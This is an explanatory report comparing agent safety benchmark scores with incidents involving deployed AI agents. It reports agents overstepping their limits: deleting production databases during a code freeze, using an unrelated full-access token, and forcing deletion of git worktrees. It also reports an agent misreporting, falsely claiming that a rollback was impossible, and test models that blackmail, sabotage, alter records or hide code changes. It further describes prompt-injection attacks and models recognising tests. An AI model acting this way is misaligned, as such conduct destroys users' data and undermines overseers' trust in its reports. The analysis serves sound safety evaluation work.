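# Gaps between agent safety benchmark scores and incidents with deployed agents

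## What is being compared, and what overfitting would mean

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line, a web browser, an email account or a database, over many steps and with little human supervision. Developers and academic researchers measure how safely agents act with agent safety suites, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for scoring what the agent does. Newer models do better on several of these suites, but people who use such agents at work still report damage. MindStudio's *GPT-5.6 Codex "Soul" Deleted a Live Database. What Does That Mean?* retells one user's account of an OpenAI coding agent deleting an entire production database during a session. Developers may have fitted their safety training to the tests, but several other things would produce the same pattern.

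### Agents, harnesses and safety training

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, describe an agent as a language model that reasons and plans, connected to components that take in text, images and tool output, components that call tools or run code, and a memory that carries information between steps. The important safety difference between an agent and a chatbot is that an agent's mistakes take effect immediately. A filter can catch a chatbot's harmful sentence before anyone reads it, but it can't restore a file that an agent has deleted. Actions that delete or overwrite data and are hard or impossible to undo are called destructive actions.

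The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold"), turns some of that text into commands and feeds the results back. The harness also sets the agent's permissions and standing instructions, and it may ask the user for approval before a risky step. So the same model can be fairly harmless in one harness and dangerous in another. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the model and the harness together. An incident, meaning a documented event outside a designed test in which an agent's action caused harm or broke an instruction, also results from the two together. A suite score and an incident can therefore involve the same model but rather different agents, because the harnesses differ.

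Developers pretrain a model on an enormous body of text and then refine it in post-training. Safety post-training aims to make the model refuse, ask or hold back where it should. One way is to give the model examples to imitate. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant has a strong goal and does not take an unethical shortcut to it. The other way is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the behaviour the developer wants. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while the models were working. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

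Either way, the training covers a limited number of situations, and the developer has to hope that the good behaviour carries over to the rest. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) splits this into two assumptions: that the behaviour persists when the model is put in a harness, and that it persists in real situations. Both assumptions can fail even if nobody trained on a test. According to Kutasov and colleagues, when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the great majority of the data meant to make them helpful and harmless was ordinary chat with no tool use. That had been enough for chatbots but was not enough for agents. This was a gap in the training rather than overfitting, though the two can look much the same to outsiders.

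### What a safety suite consists of

A suite is a collection of tasks. Each task has a fixed starting point (an instruction, some files, perhaps a mailbox) and an environment in which the agent can act. The environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated imitation of a real system. Testers often run each task several times because a model's output varies from run to run. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, then applies the scoring rule.

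The grader can look at the transcript, the full record of what the agent wrote and did, or at the outcome, the state of the environment afterwards. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, and the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. The difference can matter a great deal in a safety suite, since an agent may report that it cleaned up a folder when it deleted files the user wanted to keep.

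Scoring rules also differ in what they count as safe. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents in a sandbox and then tested them on public suites, where an agent passed an item if it called a special checking tool instead of going straight to the task's own tools. Calling the checking tool is a reasonable sign of caution, but a rule that looked for actual damage might give a different score for the same runs.

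Suites report their results as rates. The unsafe-action rate is the share of runs in which the agent does something the suite counts as unsafe. Some suites test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the agent reads. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Others have no attacker and test for overreach, where the agent goes beyond what the user asked for or allowed. A suite is public if anyone can read its tasks and in-house if only the developer can, which affects how its contents might get into training.

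### Overfitting and its four routes

Overfitting to a suite means that the gain on the suite is larger than the gain on new tasks of the same kind, and that training or selection on the suite, or on material close to it, caused the difference. Write s₀ and s₁ for the unsafe-action rate on the suite before and after a round of training, and n₀ and n₁ for the rates on new tasks. The excess gain is then

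(s₀ − s₁) − (n₀ − n₁).

Suppose the rate on the suite falls from 20% to 5%, while on freshly written tasks it falls from 20% to 15%. The gain is 15 percentage points on the suite and 5 on the new tasks, an excess of 10. The model became safer, but by much less than its suite score suggests. People who say that a model was "trained to the test" often mean that its safety did not improve at all, which is a stronger claim and needs separate evidence.

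The formula does not include incidents. They are relevant to it only if they count as new tasks of the same kind, and someone has to show that they do.

An excess can arise in four ways. The most familiar is that test items leak into the training data, because developers collect text from the internet, where public tasks appear along with papers and discussions that quote them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that most developers neither track nor disclose this contamination. A model that has read about the trap in a safety task may well avoid it, even though the task has no answer to memorise as an exam question does. Kutasov and colleagues guarded against this by using models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the test scenario.

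A model can also learn a benchmark's format or the wording of its attacks without having seen any of its items. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) documents this in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. These models rejected attacks at high rates on standard benchmarks, but they also rejected harmless text because it came late in the input, contained words common in attack samples, or covered an unfamiliar topic. An attacker who avoided those words and placed the attack earlier in the input would presumably get past the same defence more easily.

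The third route is narrow training on the behaviour that the suite samples. One developer, Anthropic, has reported an example. It had a set of tests in which a model, placed in a fictional company, could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Kutasov and colleagues generated scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided the harmful action. This lowered the misalignment rate on the tests from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of such responses lowered it to about 1%. On held-out automated audits, meaning checks kept apart from the training, this kind of training did not reduce misalignment. The researchers call it risky because it removes a means of detecting misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place.

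It is not settled how far other training material avoids the problem. The same team got an equal improvement on its tests from a much smaller dataset in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, and that model also did better on an older version of the audit. However, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports an early negative result for training on documents that portray aligned AI. The training changed behaviour in situations close to the documents, but on agentic tests the models were indistinguishable from the baseline.

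Narrow safety training may carry over badly because safe behaviour is inherently harder to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained agents to copy either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, in settings that included a simulated quadcopter and a language model doing customer-management work. The two teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. For a simple class of control problems, they also proved that a small change in the task can, in many cases, change the best safe behaviour more sharply than the best unsafe behaviour (the map from task to controller has a higher Lipschitz constant). If this holds for commercial agents, a developer could train in good faith on a broad set of tasks and still see safety lag behind on new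 ones. Whether that counts as overfitting to a *suite* depends on how close the training tasks were to the suite.

Overfitting through selection is the easiest kind to overlook, because no test material has to enter the training. Bengio and colleagues describe normal development as alternating between post-training and testing until the results meet the desired specification. Anthropic recommends evaluations partly because they give researchers metrics to optimise against. This is ordinary engineering, but it biases the reported scores. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true unsafe-action rate of 10%, and each is tested on 200 tasks. Chance alone gives each measured rate a standard error of about 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will on average show a rate of about 7%. A developer who picks that version and reports its score is reporting a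 gain of about 3 points that will vanish on new tasks.

### The inference and its rivals

Higher safety benchmark scores and continuing incidents with deployed agents do not by themselves show that developers fitted the training to the tests. Any unsafe-action rate above zero will produce some incidents given enough runs, even if the improvement carried over perfectly to deployment. There are at least six other possible explanations besides overfitting, and several of them can be true at once.

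- The suite tests something else. An agent may have become better at resisting prompt injection while the incidents involve overreach. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four suites and found no evidence that the suites rank the models alike: their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, came out at 0.10.
- Use has grown. Exposure is the number of agent runs in which a given harm was possible. If the unsafe-action rate halves while exposure triples, incidents rise by half. Bengio and colleagues in fact attribute the large increase in commercial deployment to better reliability, so safer agents can lead to more incidents.
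- The harness failed. Someone gave the agent access to a live system, or no approval prompt appeared, and an error that a sandbox would have contained did real damage.
- Attackers adapt. The attacks in a fixed suite stay as they were on the day of publication, whereas outside attackers change theirs as they learn. So do external red teams, people outside the developer who search for failures.
- The model recognises tests and acts more carefully in them. Researchers call the recognition evaluation awareness. It overlaps with overfitting where training on a suite's format is what taught the model to spot a test.
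- The new model is simply worse in the relevant respect. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, cites OpenAI's own figures from an internal simulation, in which the rate of destructive behaviour was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor GPT-5.5. In that case the test registered the decline before the public did, so the premise that scores rose does not hold for it.

Evidence consistent with overfitting will often fit one of these explanations as well. For example, after Anthropic reported substantial progress on its blackmail tests, its researchers explored a wide range of simulated deployments and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Narrow training would explain this, but it is also possible that these behaviours, which are different from blackmail and which nobody had measured before, were just as common all along.

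### The evaluation gap

The mismatch between test results and real-world behaviour extends beyond agent safety. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system's performance before deployment does not reliably predict its usefulness or risk afterwards, which they call the "evaluation gap". They attribute this gap to three limitations of current testing. First, many benchmarks do not measure what they claim to, for instance because a multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark scores can stay level while behaviour in use gets worse. In one study they cite, language models that researchers had fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. Third, testers cannot foresee every failure. For example, rephrasing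 a harmful request in the past tense has been enough to get around safety training.

Most of these examples come from chat models, though the report finds similar limitations in evaluations of agents. It discusses training on test questions as a cause of inflated *capability* scores, but applying that to safety suites is an inference that needs its own support. If test results and behavior in deployment differ this often and for so many reasons, we should expect a gap whether or not a developer fitted anything to the suite, so a gap alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

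Separating the possible explanations takes several steps, and their order matters because an early answer can make the later steps unnecessary. The first step is to identify which suites improved and on what behaviour, and the second is to establish what happened in the incidents and why. If the scores and the incidents concern different behaviours, the inference already fails. If they concern the same behaviour, the next step is to estimate exposure, so that the benchmark's failure rate and the incident count can be compared on one scale. The remaining steps, in order, are to review the findings of external red teams and other outside testers, to test directly for overfitting by comparing results on the suite with results on new or held-out tasks, and to check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's test of destructive actions and the file deletions by GPT-5.6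 in July 2026 together form a case documented well enough to try the whole sequence.

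## Reading the scores: what the suites measure and how far results have improved

Researchers have compared many recent models on four public suites: AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. Each gives a rate between 0 and 1, and a higher rate is meant to indicate less safe behavior, but the rates count different events. An improved safety score can therefore mean that agents refuse criminal requests more often, ignore planted instructions more often, or cheat less often to hit a target.

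### How each suite produces its number

AgentHarm tests whether an agent helps a user who openly wants to do harm. According to Li and colleagues, it has 110 base tasks in eleven categories, including fraud, cybercrime and disinformation, and variations bring the total to 440. The agent gets a fixed set of 104 imitation tools, and each task requires using two to eight of them in a sensible order. In a hypothetical task, a user might tell the agent to look up a company's staff and email each of them a fake invoice. A grader would check whether the agent found the staff and sent the invoices, using a checklist that people wrote for that task. A language model judges the items that depend on meaning. An agent that agrees to help but does the task badly presumably earns a lower harm score, so a low score can come from incompetence as well as from refusal.

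In *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the user is innocent and the attacker is a third party. The benchmark simulates four workplaces: an office suite, the chat program Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In one office task, the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May 2024. The agent calls a calendar tool, which returns the appointments plus a message, supposedly from the user, saying that another job has to come first. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a public reimplementation, lists the jobs an attacker may want done, such as deleting a particular file from the user's cloud drive.

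When the run ends, one small program checks whether the user got the right answer and another checks whether the attacker got their way, in this case whether the file is gone. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because a successful injection might hijack the grader too. They paired each user task with each attack in the same workplace, which turned 97 user tasks into 629 test cases. Three rates come out of this:

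- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody attacks;
- utility under attack, the share of cases in which the agent solves the user's task despite the attack and without harmful side effects;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

For GPT-4o the targeted attack success rate was 47.7%, which works out to 300 of the 629 cases.

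InjecAgent also tests prompt injection, but more simply. The model receives a single piece of poisoned data as if a tool had just returned it, rather than having to find its way through a workplace. The grader then checks whether the agent calls the attacker's tool. An invented example is a calendar entry that tells the agent to send the user's home address to a stranger. Li and colleagues count 1,054 such cases, with 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 for the attacker's. The benchmark has a base setting and an "enhanced" one with a more forceful attack prompt.

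ODCV-Bench (the Outcome-Driven Constraint Violation Benchmark) puts an agent with a command line into 40 scenarios from six professional fields and presses it to reach a target, with no attacker or malicious user involved. In an invented example, a delivery firm's agent must report 95% of parcels on time, but the log shows 88%. The agent can report the shortfall or edit the log. Each scenario has a "mandated" version, which explicitly instructs the agent to achieve the outcome, and an "incentivized" version with only the pressure of a performance target. Four language models grade the severity of any misconduct, and a run counts as misaligned if the median grade is 3 or higher. Some models do worse in the incentivized version, where they come up with the unethical shortcut themselves. Of the four suites, this one comes closest to measuring overreach, because the agent breaks a limit that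 nobody told it to break.

### Scores can move while the model stays the same

An attack success rate depends on the attack as much as on the model. Debenedetti and colleagues varied the names their injected message used for the model and the user. Against GPT-4o, the message succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it used only "the model" and "the user", 23.2% when it used a wrong name for the user, and 23.7% when it used a wrong name for the model. Choosing the best of four attack wordings for each task raised the success rate about 10 points above that of the strongest single wording.

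Scores also depend on the software used to run the tests. Inspect Evals lists two results for the same dated version of GPT-4o under the same attack. It scored 47.7% on the suite's original leaderboard and 31.4% in the reimplementation, which has its own agent loop and uses later versions of the tasks. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two figures were much closer, at 7.3% and 8.5%. So a 15-point difference between two publications may not reflect any difference between the models.

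Another weakness of AgentHarm and InjecAgent is that they don't measure whether the agent is still useful. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both. AgentDojo reports utility separately, so a reader can at least see whether a developer made the agent safer by making it less useful.

### How far results have improved

Early results were poor. Li and colleagues cite 2024 findings that GPT-4o completed 48–55% of AgentHarm's tasks without a jailbreak (a prompt meant to defeat a model's refusals) and 73% with one. InjecAgent's attacks hijacked GPT-4 in 24% of cases in the base setting and 47% in the enhanced setting.

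In 2026 Li and colleagues tested twelve newer models. They ran 50 of AgentHarm's public tasks, 50 InjecAgent cases in the enhanced setting, and 50 AgentDojo cases from each of five workplaces. For ODCV-Bench they used the grades its makers had released, which covered 78 to 80 runs per model. Eleven models finished AgentHarm, and ten of them scored between 0.04 and 0.20. The other, xAI's Grok 4.20, scored 0.74. On InjecAgent, ten models had no successful attack in 50 cases and an eleventh had one. The twelfth, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.42.

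These are large improvements, though the comparison with 2024 isn't quite like for like. Li and colleagues report the "unsafe full score" on AgentHarm, presumably the share of tasks the agent completed in full, which is stricter than a score that gives partial credit. Their judge for AgentHarm was GPT-5.4, one of the models they were testing. Zero successes in 50 attempts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, according to their 95% confidence intervals. Most models had near-zero rates in InjecAgent's base setting, so it was no longer useful for comparing them, and the enhanced setting is now close to the same point.

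ODCV-Bench dates from 2025 and has no comparable earlier results, but its scores are clearly higher than those of the other suites. They range from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.67 for Grok 4.20, and half of the twelve models broke constraints in more than a third of their runs. Most models therefore perform worst on this suite, which involves no attacker and no openly harmful request.

OpenAI's in-house results on prompt injection show a similar trend. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for resisting known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link a model to outside services.

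| Model | Score (higher is better) | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 0.649 | 35.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.971 | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the gain came in one step, between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The small drop in score at the end means that failures rose from about 2 in 1,000 to 37 in 1,000. OpenAI doesn't comment on the drop in the card or give the number of test cases, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is noise. The score covers only known attacks. OpenAI's separate score for avoiding destructive actions also rose overall between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5.

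Long series of this kind are rare because developers replace a test once most models pass it. Shortly before it launched GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced its jailbreak benchmark with a harder one in which attackers adapt over a conversation. The change was sensible, but it means the old and new scores can't be compared directly. Readers who see only the new scores might think the model had got worse. Relying on the old test alone would miss any weaknesses it no longer detected.

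Results are more mixed for ordinary work with no attacker. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, one of structured customer service and one of open-ended questions. The most recent frontier models broke the safety rules much less often overall, but severe violations persisted, and the most common kind was financial, such as a wrong charge or refund. Twelve of the 15 agents score 0.90 or more for complying with the rules, while ten score 0.50 or less on the companion measure of harm. If that measure reflects how severe the violations are, as seems likely, violations have become less frequent but not less severe.

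The same researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy climbed steadily. One of their measures is consistency, which for a task that the agent solves in a share p of repeated runs is

(2p − 1)².

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. This matters for safety because most suites report an average over runs, but a user who gives an agent access to a database needs it to behave on every run. On the open-ended benchmark, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

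### The Grok models

The improvement is not uniform across developers. xAI has published AgentHarm and AgentDojo results for three generations of its Grok models, in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). Lower is better in both columns.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | System prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 0.14 | 0.02 | Includes the refusal policy |
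| Grok 4.1, thinking | 0.14 | 0.05 | The one used in production |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | 0.04 | 0.01 | The one used in production |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 0.30 | 0.33 | Not stated for these tests |

From the thinking mode of Grok 4.1 to Grok 4.20, the AgentHarm rate doubled and the AgentDojo rate rose more than sixfold. The model itself may well have got worse, but the tests may also have changed, for example in the system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model). xAI found with Grok 4 that putting the refusal policy in the system prompt made the model less willing to carry out harmful agentic requests, and that warning the model about jailbreaks greatly reduced their success. If xAI tested Grok 4.20 without such a prompt, that could explain part of the rise.

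All three cards give an attack success rate for AgentDojo. For AgentHarm, the metric's name changed from "answer rate" to "violation rate", with no explanation of whether what is counted also changed. The AgentDojo increase is therefore more reliable, and it is also larger.

Another of xAI's own tests showed an improvement instead. In an automated audit, in which one model builds scenarios to tempt another, the rate of cooperation with misuse as an agent fell from 0.24 for Grok 4.1 to 0.18 for Grok 4.20. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, however, the rate was higher for Grok 4.20, at 0.32 compared with 0.20 for Grok 4.1. xAI attributes this to the newer model's better obedience to system prompts. A model that follows instructions more faithfully might also follow injected ones more faithfully, which would fit the AgentDojo result, although xAI doesn't draw that connection. The text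 of the Grok 4.20 card doesn't mention the deterioration on AgentDojo, and it repeats a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card about how much safety training improves robustness to attacks.

xAI's later numbers don't show whether the decline lasted. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, has neither AgentHarm nor AgentDojo. Its safety tests cover jailbreaks, refusals in chat and dual-use hacking requests, and the results are mostly low: for example, 0.04% compliance on the standard set of jailbreaks, against 0.73% for Grok 4.5. None of these tests shows whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in an email.

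### Whether the suites agree about which models are safe

If all four suites measured one underlying quality, they would rank models in roughly the same order. The agreement of only 0.10 that Li and colleagues found is a value of Kendall's W, which works as follows. Each suite ranks the models from safest (1) to least safe (n), and one adds up each model's ranks. If the suites agree, some models have very low totals and others very high ones. If they don't, the ranks cancel out and the totals bunch together. With m suites and n models, and S for the sum of squared differences between the totals and their average,

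W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

Tied models each get the average of the ranks they cover together. Each group of t tied models reduces the denominator by m(t³ − t).

Li and colleagues had complete results for eleven models on four suites. If all four suites ranked the models in the same order, the models' rank totals would be 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44, and Kendall's W would be 1. Their result has a p-value of 0.94, meaning that about 94% of random rankings would agree at least this well. They conclude that how safe a model is judged to be depends heavily on which benchmark is used.

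Unrelated rankings give a W of 1/m on average, which is 0.25 for four suites, so a W of 0.10 is less agreement than chance would usually produce. That can happen by luck, in about one case in twenty, or because one of the columns runs in the wrong direction.

The AgentDojo column is the suspect one. Li and colleagues define its attack success rate as "1 − security". By that definition, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score 1.00, which would mean every attack on them succeeded. The table shows the printed figures beside what they would be if the subtraction was a mistake.

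| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo, as printed | AgentDojo, reversed | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
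| Minimax M2.7 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | none | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

How to read these scores depends on what "security" means in the software's output. Debenedetti and colleagues describe a "security function" in the original suite that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met. Invariant Labs, which developed AgentDojo with researchers at ETH Zurich, likewise describes security as whether an attacker can achieve their goal. On that definition, a higher "security" value means more attacks succeeded, and 1 minus that value is the share that failed. The three models for which that share is 1.00 would have resisted every attack.

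Li and colleagues probably used the Inspect Evals version, since their five workplaces include "workspace plus", which the US AI safety institute added for that version. Inspect Evals defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds "targeted attack success rate" in brackets, which means the opposite. The subtraction is correct only under the first meaning, and the documentation alone doesn't show which meaning applies.

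Other results make a reversal look more likely:

- OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.4 against known injections was 0.998. The attacks and the software were different, but it is hard to see how the same model could resist nearly everything in one test and nothing in the other.
- The three models at 1.00 on AgentDojo are all at 0.00 on InjecAgent, which also tests prompt injection.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave in to 7–9% of AgentDojo's attacks in 2025. Inspect Evals supplies only one attack by default, the same one behind those figures, so a rise to 100% for a later Claude model would be an extraordinary collapse.
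- Some of AgentDojo's attacks are difficult to carry out even for a willing agent. One requires it to book a hotel *and* email out the user's personal details, and GPT-4o never managed both. A rate of 1.00 over 250 cases would mean hardly any such failures.

Some evidence also supports the printed version. xAI's AgentDojo figure for Grok 4.20 is 0.33, much closer to the printed 0.40 than to a reversed 0.60. This evidence is weakened by the two sources' disagreement on AgentHarm, where xAI reports 0.30 for the same model and Li and colleagues report 0.74. A reversal also fits Llama 4 Maverick poorly, because it would mean that 42% of attacks on the model succeeded on InjecAgent but only 8% on AgentDojo, though the model may not have been capable enough to complete the attackers' longer tasks.

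Li and colleagues defend the scores of 1.00. They argue that very capable agents follow all instructions, including injected ones, and note that AgentDojo's workplaces mostly rank the models alike. The first argument is plausible, since Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to hijack. But the agreement between workplaces doesn't show that the scores are right, because if the subtraction was wrong, it reversed the rankings in every workplace, and they would still agree.

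W depends heavily on the AgentDojo column. Recomputed from the printed table, W is 0.19 (p about 0.67) with the correction for ties and 0.15 without it. Neither matches the published 0.10, and the rounding of the printed scores is too small to explain the difference. Ties could explain it, because ten of the eleven models tie on InjecAgent, and software that orders tied models arbitrarily can easily produce 0.10. Reversing the AgentDojo column raises W to 0.56 (p about 0.01), or 0.45 without the correction for ties. Leaving out AgentDojo gives nearly the same value, 0.57, though with three suites chance alone gives 0.33 on average.

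Much of the 0.56 agreement comes from one model. With the column reversed, Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on every suite and accounts for about half of S. Without it, InjecAgent does not separate any of the remaining ten models, and the other three suites give a W of 0.48, with p about 0.17. So even if the column is upside down, the suites' rankings of the other models agree only loosely.

Reading the logs of a few of GPT-5.4's AgentDojo cases would settle the direction of the AgentDojo scores, because they would show whether the model carried out the attackers' instructions. Until then, the published W of 0.10 is poor evidence that the suites measure unrelated things, and the AgentDojo column is no evidence that frontier models have become easier to hijack. Whichever direction is right, a model's record of refusing malicious requests is a poor guide to what it will do when an honest user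 sets it a target it can't honestly meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are both among the safer models on AgentHarm, at 0.06, but on ODCV-Bench Gemini has the second-worst score, at 0.45, and Claude has the best.

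## What happened in the incidents, and what caused them

Claude Opus 4.6 broke constraints less often than any other model on ODCV-Bench, yet it was the model in one of the best-known agent incidents of 2026. On 24 April, a coding agent running on it deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. The incident is compatible with the benchmark result, since the model's rate of violations was low but not zero. It is harder to judge how much we can infer about the model from the deletion, because that depends partly on what the agent had access to and what else failed, and early press reports are often vague or wrong about both.

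### Six questions to ask about an incident

To compare incidents with one another and with test tasks, a reader needs the same facts about each. Six questions cover most of them.

1. What did the user ask for? Without the request, nobody can say whether the agent went beyond it.
2. What had the user or developer forbidden, and in what form? An agent can disobey a sentence in its instructions, but it can't easily disobey a setting that blocks the command.
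3. What did the agent do? The record should include the exact command, the model and the harness.
4. Which permissions and credentials did the agent have, and where did it get them?
5. What should have stopped the action or undone it? The usual candidates are approval prompts, sandboxes, confirmation steps and backups.
6. Who reports the incident, and on what evidence? Logs that a second party can check are worth much more than one user's recollection.

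The model involved in an incident needs checking because a harness can change models partway through a session. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a session that Anthropic's own harness had downgraded to Claude Opus 4.8 before the deletion, so it would be wrong to attribute the incident to the model the developer had chosen.

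In Mergify's *The day my AI agent deleted 29 git worktrees*, a developer describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 29 worktrees (parallel working copies of a code repository) despite two safeguards. Claude Code displays each command before running it, but the developer had been approving commands without reading them because the agent had been reliable for weeks. The version-control program Git refuses to delete a worktree that contains unsaved changes, but the agent had overridden that with `--force`. An approval prompt only works if people read it, so a model that behaves well most of the time may weaken this safeguard.

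First reports can also blame the wrong program. In March 2026, *The Invisible Git Bomb in Your AI Coding Agent* (Bob, 2026) repeated a user's claim that Claude Code was deleting uncommitted work every ten minutes. The user later traced the deletions to a tool they had built and left running for testing.

Once the facts are known, two questions help to separate the model's error from the other failures: would the harm still have happened with a careful model that had the same permissions, harness and backups, and would it still have happened if the agent had taken the same action in a well-protected system? Often either a careful model or a well-protected system would have prevented the harm, and then it is pointless to argue about which failure was the "real" cause.

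The first experiment matters more for judging a safety score, because the score is supposed to be about the model's behaviour. The size of the loss mostly reflects the second, so a large loss is not evidence that the model is especially unsafe. An agent that deletes the wrong folder does the same thing whether or not the user has a backup, but the incident only makes the news if the user doesn't have one.

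### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was trying it out in July 2025. According to Beatrice Nolan's report in Fortune, the agent wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The project was under a "code and action freeze" at the time, which was meant to prevent any change to production systems, the live systems that users depend on. Nolan doesn't report what Lemkin had asked for just before the deletion, but this omission matters little, because no request would have authorised the agent to delete live data unless it lifted the freeze.

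The agent could write to the production database while it was doing development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed this and said it should never be possible. The freeze was apparently just an instruction, because if the software had enforced it, the agent's commands would have failed. Masad's remedies fit that reading. Replit started automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system (which returns data to an earlier state), and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. These are changes to the harness and the hosting, and Masad announced no change to the model.

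After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually anyway, and concluded that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the available options. If he had believed it, the data might have been lost permanently.

The model therefore erred by changing a production system during a freeze and by giving the user false information about recovery. Replit was responsible for the agent's access to live data and for the lack of any mechanism to enforce the freeze. The damage would not have happened if the model had respected the freeze or had lacked access to the production database. The main facts are well supported, because Masad had good reason to dispute them but confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Nolan doesn't name the model behind Replit's agent, so her account alone isn't enough to compare the incident with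 that model's test scores.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The PocketOS deletion is better documented, because both PocketOS and Railway, the cloud provider that stored its data, published accounts. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X about 30 hours after the event. He was using Cursor, a popular coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6 as its model.

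The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume (a unit of storage on Railway's servers), although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains. The agent used it to send Railway a single request, which in nine seconds deleted the volume, which turned out to hold the live database.

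Crane writes that his project's configuration contained explicit safety rules, and that Cursor advertises guardrails against commands that could destroy a production environment. He also cites an earlier case in which an agent deleted files and kept going despite being told to run nothing, after which a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how Cursor enforced its planning mode. But he doesn't say whether he had set Cursor to ask for approval before running commands, so it is hard to tell whether Cursor's guardrail failed or was never on.

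Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane says that every Railway token effectively has full powers, that nothing warned him of this when he created his, and that he would never have stored it had he known. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offers narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or a single environment within it, but PocketOS's token had the widest scope available. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with more access than the work required. Both accounts may be partly right. Crane apparently couldn't have created an ordinary token that only managed domains, but he could have limited how much of his account it reached.

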